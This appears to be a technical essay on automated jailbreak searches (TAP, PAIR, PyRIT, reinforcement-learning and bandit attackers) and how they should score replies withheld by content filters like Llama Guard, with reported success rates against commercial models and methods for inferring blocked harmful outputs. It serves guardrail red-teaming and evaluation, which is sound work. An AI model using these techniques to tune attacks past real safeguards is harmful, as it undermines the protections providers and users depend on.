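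TAP checks for off-topic prompts before it queries the target, so a filter on the target can't affect the check. With GPT-4 Turbo as the target, TAP succeeded on 84% of requests with an average of 22.5 queries, compared with 72% and 55.4 queries without the check. Mehrotra and colleagues suggest that off-topic prompts can otherwise fill all ten places at the end of a round and displace the useful ones.

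Blocks can crowd the tree in a similar way, and the off-topic check does not prevent this. The evaluator's instructions reserve a score of 1 for replies that refuse or are unrelated to the request. A filter's stock message reads as a refusal, so it would normally get a 1 too. For example, ten surviving prompts might produce 40 variations, of which the check removes eight. TAP sends the other 32, and an output filter withholds 28 of the replies, seven of them harmful. The remaining four prompts get bland answers, which the evaluator rates 2 or 3.

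TAP keeps all four prompts that got bland answers, because they have the highest scores. That leaves six places for 28 prompts tied at 1. If the program picks at random, it keeps on average 1.5 of the seven prompts that the model had given a harmful answer to, and it has a 14% chance of keeping none. In practice the choice may be worse than random, because many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order. The six places would then go to whichever blocked prompts came first in the list, and those may all be variations of the same two or three parents.

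Four of the 32 prompts that TAP sent (12.5%) got bland answers, but those four now make up 40% of the tree. If this happens for several rounds, the search will specialise in questions that get answered because the answers are worth little.

There is some evidence that ties harm the search less than this suggests. Mehrotra and colleagues also ran TAP with a yes-or-no evaluator. A yes ends the search, so every prompt left in the tree had the same score, and the choice of the top ten was arbitrary in every round. This version succeeded on 43 of 50 requests (86%), against 42 (84%) with the 10-point scale, and used about the same number of queries. On this evidence, TAP gained little or nothing from ranking its failed prompts.

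However, the target in that experiment had no filter, so the attacker could still read each reply. A reply that refuses one part of a request but discusses another gives the attacker useful information even if the score doesn't change. A block removes both the reply and the score. The attacker sees the same stock sentence after every blocked attempt, and if that sentence reads like a refusal, the attacker will revise the prompt to persuade a model that may already have complied. The yes-or-no result is encouraging for searches with coarse scores, but it doesn't apply when the attacker can't read the replies.

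TAP's results also support erring toward failure when scoring blocks. When Mehrotra and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the evaluator, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 4%. The weaker evaluator wrongly labeled responses as jailbreaks, and each false success ended a search, whereas a false failure makes TAP lose at most one branch. False successes also ended searches when the evaluator was a simple text check that counted any reply without phrases such as "I'm sorry" as a jailbreak. An empty string returned by a filter would always pass that check, so a tester who uses one needs a rule that scores blocks as failures before the check runs.

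### TAP on models guarded by Llama Guard

Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP with Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, filtering each target model's replies. Llama Guard checked each prompt and reply together. TAP received the reply if Llama Guard classified the pair as safe, and a one-line apology if not. TAP had no special rule for these apologies, so it treated blocks as refusals.

| Target model | Success, no filter | Success, Llama Guard | Mean queries, no filter | Mean queries, Llama Guard |
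|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 84% | 23.1 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 84% | 28.8 | 27.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 80% | 22.5 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 96% | 16.2 | 50.0 |
| PaLM 2 | 98% | 78% | 16.2 | 28.1 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 90% | 12.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 44% | 116.2 | 107.9 |

Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that TAP's success rates stay close to those on unprotected models. That's true for most of the rows, but the rates for PaLM 2 and Claude 3 Opus fell by 20 and 16 points. The eight-point rise for GPT-3.5 Turbo shows how noisy these figures are, since a filter has no obvious way of making a model easier to attack and eight points is only four requests out of 50.

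So the search still worked when it treated blocks as refusals. On GPT-4o, TAP found about as many jailbreaks as before but needed three times as many queries. Blocks could have been wasting its attempts, but any working filter would be expected to increase the number of queries, however the search scored blocks. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it didn't include a second version of TAP that treated blocks differently. Mehrotra and colleagues also don't report how many replies Llama Guard withheld. If it withheld few, TAP rarely had a round full of ties.

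PAIR is an earlier method that refines one prompt at a time and doesn't branch or prune. With Llama Guard in place, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo halved, from 44% to 22%. Perhaps uninformative scores do less harm to a search that follows several branches, because it doesn't depend on any one score. But PAIR also sent far fewer queries in the guarded test, 15.3 on average against 47.1, so its success rate may have fallen because it made fewer attempts.

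### PyRIT's version

PyRIT includes its own implementation of TAP, with a smaller tree. Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.TreeOfAttacksWithPruningAttack* lists the defaults as three branches, two variations of each and five rounds. Each round then keeps three of six prompts, so if a filter blocks five of them, at least two of the three are arbitrary picks.

PyRIT's documentation doesn't specify whether this version scores a blocked branch or drops it. The page on the attack mentions pruning only for branches that score low or go off topic. The newer reference, Microsoft's *pyrit executor attack*, describes the same steps and doesn't mention blocks either.

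According to *pyrit score*, Microsoft's reference for PyRIT's scorers, a scorer that has nothing to rate because a filter blocked the reply returns 0.0 if it uses a numerical scale and "false" if it gives yes-or-no verdicts. Microsoft wants every attack program to get a consistent value for an unsuccessful attack without needing special code for blocks. If TAP relies on this default, a blocked branch scores 0.0 and ranks last or ties for last.

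But PyRIT has more than one way to call a scorer. The basic function scores a reply even if it carries an error mark. A second function, which combines a main scorer with auxiliary ones, skips such replies by default, leaving the blocked branch without a score. The TAP code could then delete that branch or rank it last. These choices produce different trees, so a tester who assumes the wrong one will misread the results.

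A tester can quickly check how a particular version of PyRIT scores blocks by pointing the attack at a dummy target that blocks some harmless prompts, then looking at the stored scores. PyRIT's result printer leaves out pruned conversations by default but can include them.

Another weakness of the scorer's default is that PyRIT returns 0.0 for technical errors as well as blocks. A prompt that the filter stopped therefore gets the same score as one that hit a rate limit. The written rationale stored with each score records which of the two occurred, but a search that ranks branches by number won't use it. However, PyRIT's `score_blocked_content` setting makes the scorer rate whatever text arrived before a filter cut off a reply, so a harmful fragment doesn't automatically score zero.

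### Learning from a group of attempts

Because a reinforcement-learning search trains the attacker on its scores, a wrong score can affect every prompt the attacker writes afterwards. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia that tests the guardrails around financial-services models. In each of 50 rounds, the program picks four attack goals and the attacker writes 12 prompts for each. A scorer rates how well the target complied with its policy, from 0 to 1, and the attacker's reward is one minus that rating. A reward above 0.75 counts as a successful attack.

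The program doesn't train on the rewards directly. It compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same goal:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ (group standard deviation + 0.1)

Training makes the attacker more likely to write that prompt again if the advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The program also limits advantages to between −4 and 4 so that no single attempt can dominate.

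If a filter blocks all 12 attempts and each gets a reward of zero, the group mean and every advantage are also zero, so the attacker learns nothing from the group. The same would happen if all 12 attempts succeeded with the same reward, because the formula uses only differences within the group. Liu and colleagues discard any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.001. If they kept such a group, the only remaining influence would be a separate term in the training formula that pulls the attacker back towards the model it started from.

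Liu and colleagues use graded scores partly to avoid this. A reply that goes some way towards breaking the policy scores higher than a clear refusal, so a group can be informative even if no attack succeeds. But a blocked response leaves no reply to grade, so a round against a strict filter can use up 48 queries without changing the attacker.

A group with one unblocked answer can be worse than a group in which every attempt is blocked. Suppose the filter blocks 11 attempts and the twelfth gets a mild answer worth 0.3. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.083. The mild answer then has an advantage of +1.50, and each blocked attempt has −0.14. Scoring blocks as zero therefore gives them a negative advantage whenever another attempt in the group scores above zero. A blocked prompt to which the model had given a fully harmful reply gets the same −0.14 as one the model would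 never have answered.

The 0.1 in the formula limits this effect. Without it, the mild answer would have an advantage of +3.32, as would any single positive reward among 11 zeros, even 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the gap. With the 0.1, a reward of 0.01 gets an advantage of only +0.09. A tester who expects many blocks therefore has good reason to keep a term like this, because when most of a group is blocked, one trivial difference can decide what the attacker learns.

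Scoring blocks as zero may also slow the search. Liu and colleagues start with detailed, specific goals and introduce vaguer ones as the attacker accumulates wins. If a filter turns most potential wins into zeros, the attacker will presumably spend longer on the detailed goals.

### Timeouts that look like failures

The same arithmetic shows why an error must not get a zero. Suppose nine of the 12 attempts earn 0.5 each and the other three time out. If the program records the timeouts as zeros, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation, calculated over all 12 attempts, is about 0.217. The nine valid attempts then get an advantage of +0.39 each, and the three timeouts get −1.18 each.

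Training will now make the attacker less likely to write the three untested prompts and slightly more likely to write the nine that all scored the same, although the two sets differed only because of a slow server. If the program leaves out the timeouts, the nine remaining rewards are all 0.5, every advantage is zero, and the attacker correctly learns nothing.

Liu and colleagues handle errors in two stages. When the target returns an empty reply, or the scorer returns something the program can't read, the program records a placeholder score that means full compliance, so the attempt earns zero. Before training, it removes the attempt from the group and records it separately. The placeholder prevents any step in between from counting an error as a win. Early checks by hand had found that the rewards overstated the number of genuine bypasses, partly because of faults in the evaluation software.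 If the removal step fails, the attacker gets a misleading training signal of the −1.18 kind, but the tester doesn't report a false weakness.

The rule follows from how the formula works, and I see no serious argument against it. Liu and colleagues did not compare attackers trained with and without the rule, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy* for its testing toolkit Inspect also distinguishes wrong answers, which count in the denominator, from broken connections and failed judges, which the scorer should record differently.

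Liu and colleagues' program would treat a block in one of two ways, depending on how the filter reports it. If the filter returns an apology, the scorer will probably score it as a safe reply, and the attacker will train on a zero. If the filter returns an empty string, the program will treat the block as an error and remove it. Two filters that block the same replies could therefore produce different attackers.

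The case for removing timeouts doesn't extend to blocks. Over a long run, random timeouts affect good and bad prompts alike, so their zeros mostly add noise. A single outage can still do harm if it affects only one strategy, and long replies may time out more often than short ones. A filter reacts to the text, so its zeros fall on the same kinds of prompt in every round and steadily train the attacker to avoid them. Sometimes that penalty is appropriate. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, the attacker has to include a given piece of personal data in its prompt, and a prompt that leaves it out earns zero and stays in training. The attacker caused that failure and can correct it. It also caused the block, but a zero doesn't show whether it needs to change what it asked or how the model answered.

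For systems with an input filter, Liu and colleagues still give blocked prompts a score of zero, but they add a staged reward for prompts that reach the model, so their method begins to use the block as information.

### Scores below zero

Some searches go further and punish blocks. SneakyPrompt (2023), an early search against text-to-image models, gave blocked prompts a score below zero.

Penalizing a block instead of scoring it zero lets the search distinguish it from a refusal, but ranks the two in a doubtful order. The refusal gets the higher score even though it shows that the model declined, while a block by an output filter may conceal a harmful reply.

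Suppose a filter blocks 11 attempts and the model refuses the twelfth. If blocks and refusals both earn zero, the attacker learns nothing. If each block earns −1 instead, Liu and colleagues' formula gives the refusal an advantage of +2.44 and each block −0.22, so training pushes the attacker strongly towards a prompt that failed completely. If the filter blocks all 12 attempts, the rewards are equal again and the penalty has no effect, even though this is when a signal would be most useful.

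In a pruning search such as TAP, only the order of the scores matters, so a penalty of −1 has the same effect as a penalty of −100. Either way, the search keeps refused prompts ahead of blocked ones. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is to request something harmless. An off-topic check removes the most obvious cases, but it won't catch a prompt that makes the right request but is worded so cautiously that the model always declines.

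A penalty makes more sense if blocks harm the tester, for example if the operator suspends accounts that trigger the filter too often. Even then, the tester could cap the number of blocks per strategy, which limits the harm without rewarding the attacker for refusals.

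## Leaving blocked attempts out of the average

Scoring a blocked attempt as zero may record a failure when the model complied. The program can instead leave the attempt out of the strategy's average, since the judge had no reply to score. Liu and colleagues' program does this with timeouts, where it is the right choice. In a bandit search, however, leaving out an attempt affects both the strategy's average and the program's measure of how much evidence it has about the strategy, and a filter can distort both.

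### How a bandit search chooses

A bandit search has a limited budget and several strategies with unknown success rates. If it always repeats the strategy with the best average so far, it may settle on one that got lucky early. If it divides its attempts evenly, it wastes many of them on poor strategies. A common compromise is a family of rules called upper confidence bound, or UCB. Before each attempt, the program calculates an index for every strategy and tries the one with the highest:

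index = average reward + uncertainty bonus

The bonus is large when the program has few recorded rewards for a strategy, and it shrinks as rewards come in.

Two other rules are common. An ε-greedy search usually picks the strategy with the best average but picks one at random in a small share of attempts, such as 10%. Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each strategy's success rate, draws a value from each, and tries the strategy with the highest draw. A strategy with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw.

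Researchers compare these rules by their regret, which is the expected reward a program loses by not choosing the best strategy every time. If the best strategy succeeds 30% of the time and the program tries one that succeeds 20% of the time, that attempt adds 0.1 to the regret. A program that learns makes these mistakes less often over time, so its regret grows more slowly than the number of attempts. If its regret grows linearly, the program keeps losing reward at the same rate however long it runs.

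### Rewards in three published searches

Three recent attack searches use bandits, and none of the papers' main texts gives a withheld reply a value of its own.

*Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) treats ten styles of prompt as the arms of a bandit. Llama Guard rates the target's reply as safe or unsafe, and the bandit uses that rating as its reward. The targets included open-weight models and three commercial OpenAI models. On one of the two benchmarks, the reported success rate comes from a different test, which counts a reply as a success unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals. If a filter returned an empty string, Llama Guard would presumably rate it safe and the bandit would record a zero, but that success rate would count the same attempt as a success.

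In *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026), each arm is a combination of texts that the program inserts into the attacker model's instructions. An evaluator model rates the prompt and reply together, and a small neural network learns to predict that rating. The main experiments ran 10,000 attempts against each of three open-weight models, with no mention of a content filter. The published algorithm updates the network after every attempt and has no step for skipping attempts without a rating.

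*Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as 1 if a request elicits a harmful response and 0 if it doesn't. Read literally, this definition scores every blocked attempt as 0. The judge compares the reply with the original request, because a rewritten prompt may hide what the attacker wanted. The main tests used 15 open-weight models, which testers can run without a provider's filters. After a small trial on the commercial model Grok, Shukla and colleagues note that undisclosed prompt filtering makes it hard to evaluate the underlying model.

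A tester who runs one of these programs against a filtered system will therefore probably get a score of zero for each blocked attempt unless someone changes the code.

### What the two averages estimate

Scoring a block as zero and leaving it out produce averages of different quantities:

average with zeros = chance of passing the filter × chance of harm given passing

average with omission = chance of harm given passing

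For strategy A in the running example, the first is the delivered success rate, 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, and the second is the answered-only success rate, 0.50. For B, they are 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18 and 0.20. Here the search also uses these rates to choose what to try next.

Leaving out blocked attempts therefore makes sense only for a tester who wants to know the model compliance rate. In the example, it ranks the strategies correctly by that rate, but only by luck, because the same log would also be consistent with a compliance rate of 10% for A.

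### The next attempt

Mahrooghi and colleagues adapted UCB to missing rewards, and their simplest algorithm counts only observed rewards in both the average and the bonus. With a budget of 1,000 attempts and the exploration setting from their first simulation, the bonus is:

bonus = √(ln 1000 ÷ observed attempts)

After the first 100 attempts with each strategy, the indexes are as follows.

| | Observed attempts | Average | Bonus | Index |
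|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, blocks left out | 20 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 1.09 |
| B, blocks left out | 90 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| A, blocks as zeros | 100 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| B, blocks as zeros | 100 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.44 |

A search that leaves out blocked attempts tries A next, while one that scores them as zeros tries B. Leaving them out raises A's index because it removes 80 unsuccessful attempts from the average and makes A look almost untested, which more than doubles the bonus.

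More attempts won't correct this. A's average of 0.50 is already higher than B's whole index of 0.48, so if that average holds, the program will use all 800 remaining attempts on A. About 640 of them would be blocked and about 80 would deliver harmful replies, whereas 800 attempts with B would deliver about 144. A tester looking for weaknesses in the model might still prefer A, even though nobody can read the blocked replies.

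The search that scores blocks as zeros keeps trying both strategies. After about 107 more attempts with B, B's bonus has shrunk enough that A has the higher index. If both averages stay the same, the program makes roughly 770 of its 1,000 attempts with B and 230 with A.

### A strategy that never gets an answer

Suppose a filter withholds every reply to a third strategy, C. If the program leaves out blocks, C has no observed attempts, and the formula divides by zero. Programs usually treat the result as an infinite bonus so that they try every new strategy at least once. Here the program tries C, gets a block, records nothing and calculates the same infinite bonus again, so it will use its whole budget on C.

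A programmer would probably notice that. A less obvious case is when C gets 20 harmless answers before the operator tightens the filter, which then blocks everything. C's average is 0 and its bonus is 0.59, so its index is higher than B's, which is 0.48. Since no later attempt gets an answer, C's count and index stay the same, and the program keeps choosing C even though it has never worked. Some versions of UCB replace ln 1000 with the logarithm of the number of attempts so far, but this doesn't help, because C's bonus then grows faster than B's.

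Thompson sampling has the same weakness. Suppose the program starts by treating every success rate for C between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and the best other strategy settles at 20%. C's distribution never changes, so its random draw will be higher about 80% of the time. In an ε-greedy search, the outcome depends on the average the programmer gives untested strategies. If it is 0, the program will seldom try C, and if it is 1, the program will hardly try anything else.

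Scoring blocks as zeros avoids this problem. Even if C starts with no results, its index falls below B's 0.44 after 36 blocks. A tester who prefers to leave blocks out can get similar protection by having the program set a strategy aside after a fixed number of blocks in a row. The tester could also count every attempt in the bonus but only answered attempts in the average. C's bonus would then no longer stay high, but A's bonus would be calculated as if its 20 answers were 100.

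### When the gaps are random

Omission works well if blocks have nothing to do with the strategy or the reply. Mahrooghi and colleagues prove that if the program observes each reward with the same probability γ, the expected regret of their adapted UCB grows no faster than:

√(n × T × ln T ÷ γ)

Here n is the number of strategies, T is the number of attempts, and constant factors are left out. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √(nT ÷ γ), so omission is close to optimal. If 80% of rewards are missing at random, γ is 0.2 and the upper bound is about 2.2 times what it would be with complete data, so the search still learns, but more slowly.

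The simulation had ten arms with average rewards drawn at random between 0 and 1. The program made 10,000 attempts in each of 20 runs and observed between 50% and 100% of the rewards, depending on the setting. As expected, regret grew faster when the program observed fewer rewards.

These results support leaving out random timeouts, but a filter usually blocks some strategies more than others. *Effective Dimension in Bandit Problems under Censorship* (Guinet, Amin and Jaillet, 2023) allows each arm its own probability of giving feedback, and finds that missing feedback has roughly the same effect on regret as adding arms. The "effective dimension", which replaces the number of arms in the regret bound, is the sum of 1 ÷ p over all the arms, where p is the arm's probability of giving feedback. For A and B it is 1 ÷ 0.2 + 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.1, so two strategies behind this filter are about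 as hard to search as six without one. A strategy that gets an answer 1% of the time adds 100. As p approaches zero the sum grows without limit, so the bound gives no guarantee for a strategy like C.

Guinet and colleagues conclude that UCB remains reliable when feedback is missing, but they assume that, within each arm, the chance of feedback doesn't depend on the reward. In the running example, B meets this condition but A doesn't.

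### Small samples and invented outcomes

Regret bounds describe long runs, but many attack searches are short. In *Some performance considerations when using multi-armed bandit algorithms*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2022) simulated clinical trials with two treatments and 82 to 526 patients. Up to half of the outcomes for either treatment were missing, at random within that treatment, and the algorithms used only the observed outcomes.

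UCB kept assigning patients to the treatment with missing outcomes, because that treatment appeared to need more testing. In one scenario, the new treatment worked for 20% of patients and the old one for 10%. UCB normally gave the better treatment to about 70–80% of patients. When half of the old treatment's outcomes were missing, it gave the better treatment to only about half of patients, hardly more than a coin toss would. This happened even though the gaps were unrelated to the outcomes.

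A greedy algorithm that always chose the highest average could make the opposite mistake and neglect the treatment with missing outcomes. When the treatments worked for 80% and 90% of patients and many outcomes were missing for the better one, it gave that treatment to fewer than half of the patients, because it tended to settle early on whichever treatment had more recorded successes. In trials with two equally poor treatments, however, the greedy algorithm, like UCB, favoured the one with missing outcomes. Attack searches against well-defended systems also usually have low success rates, so leaving out blocked attempts is likely to draw either kind of search towards heavily filtered strategies.

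Thompson sampling was hardly affected in these trials. This is encouraging for moderate block rates, but Chen and colleagues only tested cases where at most half of the outcomes were missing, well below A's 80% and C's 100%.

They also tried filling the gaps with their version of mean imputation, which replaces each missing outcome with a random success or failure, using the treatment's observed success rate as the probability of success. This largely stopped UCB from assigning too many patients to the treatment with gaps. It didn't help greedy algorithms that had settled on the wrong treatment early, because the imputed outcomes were based on the same poor estimates that had led to that choice. Imputation also made another algorithm, the Gittins index, perform worse in one case. With success rates of 80% and 90% and half of the outcomes missing, it assigned about 90% of patients to the better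 treatment without imputation and about 80% with it.

For strategy A, imputation would turn about 40 of the 80 blocks into successes. The average would stay near 0.50, and the bonus would fall from 0.59 to 0.26 because the program would count 100 outcomes. This would remove the inflated bonus but leave the doubtful average, and the program would still choose A over B. Strategy C would gain even more from imputation. Chen and colleagues assume a 50% success rate for a treatment with no observed outcomes, so the program would, on average, count half of C's blocks as successes.

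### Gaps that depend on something in the log

Sometimes the tester has recorded the reason for the gaps. Mahrooghi and colleagues consider a side variable that the program observes on every attempt and that fully accounts for any link between the gaps and the rewards. Their algorithm averages the rewards separately for each value of the variable, then combines these averages, weighting each by how often that value occurs among all attempts, including those with no recorded reward.

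Ignoring such a variable can provably lead to linear regret. The proof constructs two arms that no program can distinguish without access to the variable. In attack search, for example, strategies D and E might both use long and short prompts, with the model complying with every long prompt and refusing every short one.

| Per 1,000 attempts | Strategy D | Strategy E |
|---|---|---|
| Long prompts sent | 900 | 100 |
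| Long prompts answered | 90 | 90 |
| Short prompts sent | 100 | 900 |
| Short prompts answered | 90 | 90 |
| Harmful answers | 90 | 90 |
| Model compliance rate | 90% | 10% |

Both strategies produce 180 answers, of which 90 are harmful. A search that leaves out blocks gives both an average of 50%, and a search that counts blocks as zeros gives both 9%. Neither method ranks D above E, however long the search runs. If success means compliance, splitting attempts evenly yields 400 fewer expected successes per 1,000 attempts than using only D. Keeping separate averages for long and short prompts gives compliance rates of 100% and 0%. Weighting these by the number of prompts of each length sent gives the correct rates of 90% for D and 10% for E. The tie doesn't matter to a tester who cares only about harmful answers that get past the filter, because both strategies produce them equally often.

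Ordinary UCB can perform poorly even when few rewards are missing. Mahrooghi and colleagues simulated ten arms and a side variable with five values, and let the program observe 80–100% of the rewards for each combination of arm and value. They ran the simulation ten times, with 100,000 attempts each. The regret of ordinary UCB grew almost linearly, while their algorithm did much better. They found a similar difference in a bandit built from the records of 418 patients with a liver disease.

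Their algorithm needs a fairly large budget because it begins by trying every strategy (ln T)² times, where T is the total number of attempts. With ten strategies and a budget of 1,000 attempts, it would try each strategy about 48 times in this first stage, using nearly half of the budget.

### Why reweighting fails behind an input filter

This method seems well suited to input filters, because whether a prompt is blocked depends on the prompt itself, which the tester has. The tester can use it to weight each observed reward by 1 ÷ (its chance of being observed). If similar prompts pass the filter one time in five, each answer counts five times, to make up for the four that are missing. Statisticians call this a Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

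The calculation works only if every kind of prompt has some chance of passing. Suppose a strategy contains 100 prompts, and a deterministic filter passes 40 and blocks 60. The model gives harmful answers to 10 of the 40. Each of those 40 prompts had a 100% chance of passing, so each answer gets a weight of 1. The other 60 have no answers to weight. If the tester instead uses the strategy's overall pass rate of 40% for every answer, the estimate is (10 ÷ 0.4) ÷ 100, or 25%, which is the same as the answered-only success rate. The worst-case bounds still run from 10% to 70%.

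Mahrooghi and colleagues also describe a "doubly robust" estimator, which combines the weights with a model that predicts the missing rewards. It gives the right answer in the long run if either the weights or the predictions are correct. But this also assumes that every value of the side variable has some chance of producing an observed reward. For the 60 blocked prompts, the estimator relies entirely on predictions from prompts that the filter treated differently, and there are no answers from the blocked group to check those predictions against.

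Reweighting can work if the filter's result for the same prompt varies at random. Even then, a prompt with a 2% chance of passing gets a weight of 50, so one unusual answer can change the whole estimate.

### Finding a side variable for an output filter

An output filter reacts to the reply itself, so its gaps are missing not at random. Mahrooghi and colleagues show that a program can still recover the average reward if it has a side variable that meets three conditions:

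- Every possible outcome must have some chance of getting through.
- Among replies with the same strategy and outcome, the side variable must be unrelated to whether the filter blocks them.
- The side variable must be distributed differently for different outcomes, so that it carries information about the missing ones.

Strategy A shows how the method works. Suppose the provider reports the length of every reply, even when the filter withholds the text. Of A's 10 harmful answers, 8 are long and 2 are short. Of its 10 harmless answers, 2 are long and 8 are short. Among the 80 blocked replies, 52 are long and 28 are short. Let h be the number of blocked harmful replies for each harmful answer, and s the same ratio for harmless ones. If length has no effect on blocking beyond its link to harm, then:

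8h + 2s = 52

2h + 8s = 28

The solution is h = 6 and s = 2, so the filter must have blocked 60 harmful replies and 20 harmless ones, which gives a compliance rate of 70%. The observe-only run produced the same rate, but this calculation didn't require the withheld text.

The result depends heavily on the second condition. Suppose the filter blocked the same 60 harmful and 20 harmless replies, but was stricter with long harmless replies than with short ones, blocking 10 of 12 long ones and 10 of 18 short ones. The blocked replies would include 58 long and 22 short ones. The equations would give h = 7 and s = 1, and the tester would report a compliance rate of 80% instead of 70%. The tester could not detect the mistake from the log. Such a filter is quite likely, because a long reply gives a classifier more text that might look suspicious.

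When the side variable is only weakly linked to harm, the estimate is more sensitive to chance variation in the data. If 6 of the 10 harmful answers and 4 of the 10 harmless ones were long, the method would still give 70% with typical data. But if four more of the blocked replies happened to be long instead of short, the estimate would rise to 90%, compared with 77% under the original split. Mahrooghi and colleagues assume that the link is not very weak, and acknowledge that their method needs a lot of computation and data. Their simulation used ten arms, five outcomes, five values of the side variable and 100,000 attempts. Every outcome in it had at least a 50% chance of being observed, whereas only 14% of A's harmful replies got through the filter.

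Other candidates have problems too. The prompt's topic is always available and probably predicts compliance, but it violates the second condition because filters make more false positives on some topics than on others. The filter's own score is worse, because it directly determines which replies the filter blocks.

A more promising candidate is whether a similar model without a filter complies with the same prompts. Its replies don't pass through the target's filter, and the two models may well comply with many of the same prompts. But a prompt that works on both models may also draw a more blatant reply from the target, which the filter is more likely to catch. The tester can't measure this effect without reading some of the withheld replies. If the operator releases a random sample of them, the tester can estimate the compliance rate directly and no longer needs the side variable.

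## Using a block as information

A program can record the filter's verdict and the judge's harm score separately for each attempt, instead of scoring a block as zero or leaving it out. Every valid attempt has a verdict, but the program leaves the harm score blank when there is no readable reply.

| Outcome | Filter verdict | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Input block | blocked before the model ran | blank |
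| Output block | blocked after the model replied | blank |
| Model refusal | passed | 0 |
| Harmful reply | passed | up to 1 |

If the search records the filter's verdict and the response's score in separate fields, it can distinguish a strategy that the filter usually blocks from one that the model always refuses. It can't do this if it only records a score of zero for both. How much it can learn about the model from the filter's verdict depends on the filter's accuracy and on whether the filter acted before or after the model.

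### Output blocks and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a withheld reply was harmful. The tester needs the share of all replies that are harmful (the prior), the share of harmful replies that the filter blocks (its recall) and the share of harmless replies that it blocks (its false positive rate):

P(harmful given blocked) = recall × prior ÷ [recall × prior + false positive rate × (1 − prior)]

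The model card for Meta's content filter *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 11% for English replies. If 30 of every 100 replies are harmful, the filter blocks about 20.7 of them, along with 7.7 of the 70 harmless ones. A block therefore raises the probability of harm from 30% to 73%. Early in a search, when perhaps 2% of replies are harmful, a block raises the probability from 2% to only 11%, so nearly nine in ten blocks are false positives.

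How strongly a block indicates harm depends on the ratio of the filter's recall to its false positive rate, which is about 6 for English. For the other languages that Meta tested, recall is only 43% but the false positive rate is 3%, so the ratio is about 14. Although the filter misses more harm in those languages, a block is stronger evidence of harm and would raise a 30% probability of harm to 86%.

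For strategy B in the running example, the filter blocked 10% of harmful replies and 10% of harmless ones, so the ratio is 1 and a block leaves the probability of harm at 20%. For strategy A, the rates were 86% and 67%, so a block raises the probability only from 70% to 75%. A tester who applied Meta's English figures to the same priors would get 61% for B and 94% for A after a block. But Meta's figures are averages over 13 categories of harm in its own test set, and a strategy found by an attack search may not resemble any of them.

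The tester can sometimes detect such a mismatch. If the accuracy figures were right, the overall block rate would determine the model compliance rate:

compliance rate = (block rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

With Meta's figures, this gives 119% for A, which is impossible. For B it gives −2%, even though the tester has already read 18 harmful replies. Even a plausible result wouldn't prove the figures right. The true rates for A give the correct 70%, but nobody can know them without reading some of the withheld replies.

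Xin and colleagues recorded filter verdicts and harm scores separately, and their results show that the two can be only loosely related. When they ran PAIR against Llama 2 7B, 25% of attempts produced a reply that the judge rated harmful. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2% of the replies, Llama Guard 6% and PromptGuard 55%. PromptGuard was trained to recognise attack prompts, so it is poorly suited to checking replies. Even if it caught every harmful reply, more than half of its flags would be on replies that the judge rated harmless.

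### Input blocks

An input filter's verdict on a given prompt doesn't depend on what the model would have written, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is 1 and the tester learns nothing directly about the model. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested several input filters on the same harmful medical questions. Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98%, while OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%. These figures would have been the same with any model behind the filters.

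The prompt's wording may still help predict whether the model would have complied, but the tester could have made that prediction without the block.

If a program counts blocks and refusals together, a change in the filter can look like a change in the model. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, sent sets of 100 prompts to two open-weight models behind an input filter and counted the two outcomes separately. When the filter checked the prompts as sent, it blocked 28–30 per set, and the models refused 34–44 of the rest. When the filter instead checked the plain request underlying each prompt, it blocked 98, and the models refused about one. The models refused less because only two prompts per set reached them, not because they had become more willing to comply.

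The percentages in the title are the filter's share of all refusals. This share was 41–45% in the first case and 99% in the second, and it fell to 0% when none of the harmful request reached the filter. Zhang and colleagues obtained these figures without new queries by searching stored replies for the exact message that the filter always returned. A looser text search would have counted some of the models' own refusals as blocks. Their software counts empty replies as refusals, so on a commercial model it could attribute the provider's blocks to the model, but these two open-weight models had no provider's filter.

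### A staged reward for input filters

An attack on a system with an input filter can fail at the filter or at the model. If both failures earn zero, a reinforcement-learning search can't learn which prompts reached the model. Liu and colleagues propose a staged reward for such systems. A blocked request gets the lowest reward without a call to the judge. A prompt that gets a generated reply can earn an intermediate reward, even if the reply is a refusal.

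If the filter blocks eight of the 12 attempts in a group and the model refuses the other four, equal rewards would again teach the attacker nothing. If each refusal instead earns 0.2 and each block zero, the group mean is 0.067 and the standard deviation is 0.094. The group-relative formula then gives each refused prompt an advantage of about +0.69 and each blocked prompt about −0.34, so training makes the attacker more likely to write prompts like the four that reached the model.

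The bonus matters less once an attack succeeds. If one of the four prompts gets a fully harmful reply worth 1, that prompt's advantage is +2.31, while the three refused prompts get +0.18 and the blocked ones get −0.36. Without the bonus, the refused and blocked prompts would all get −0.22.

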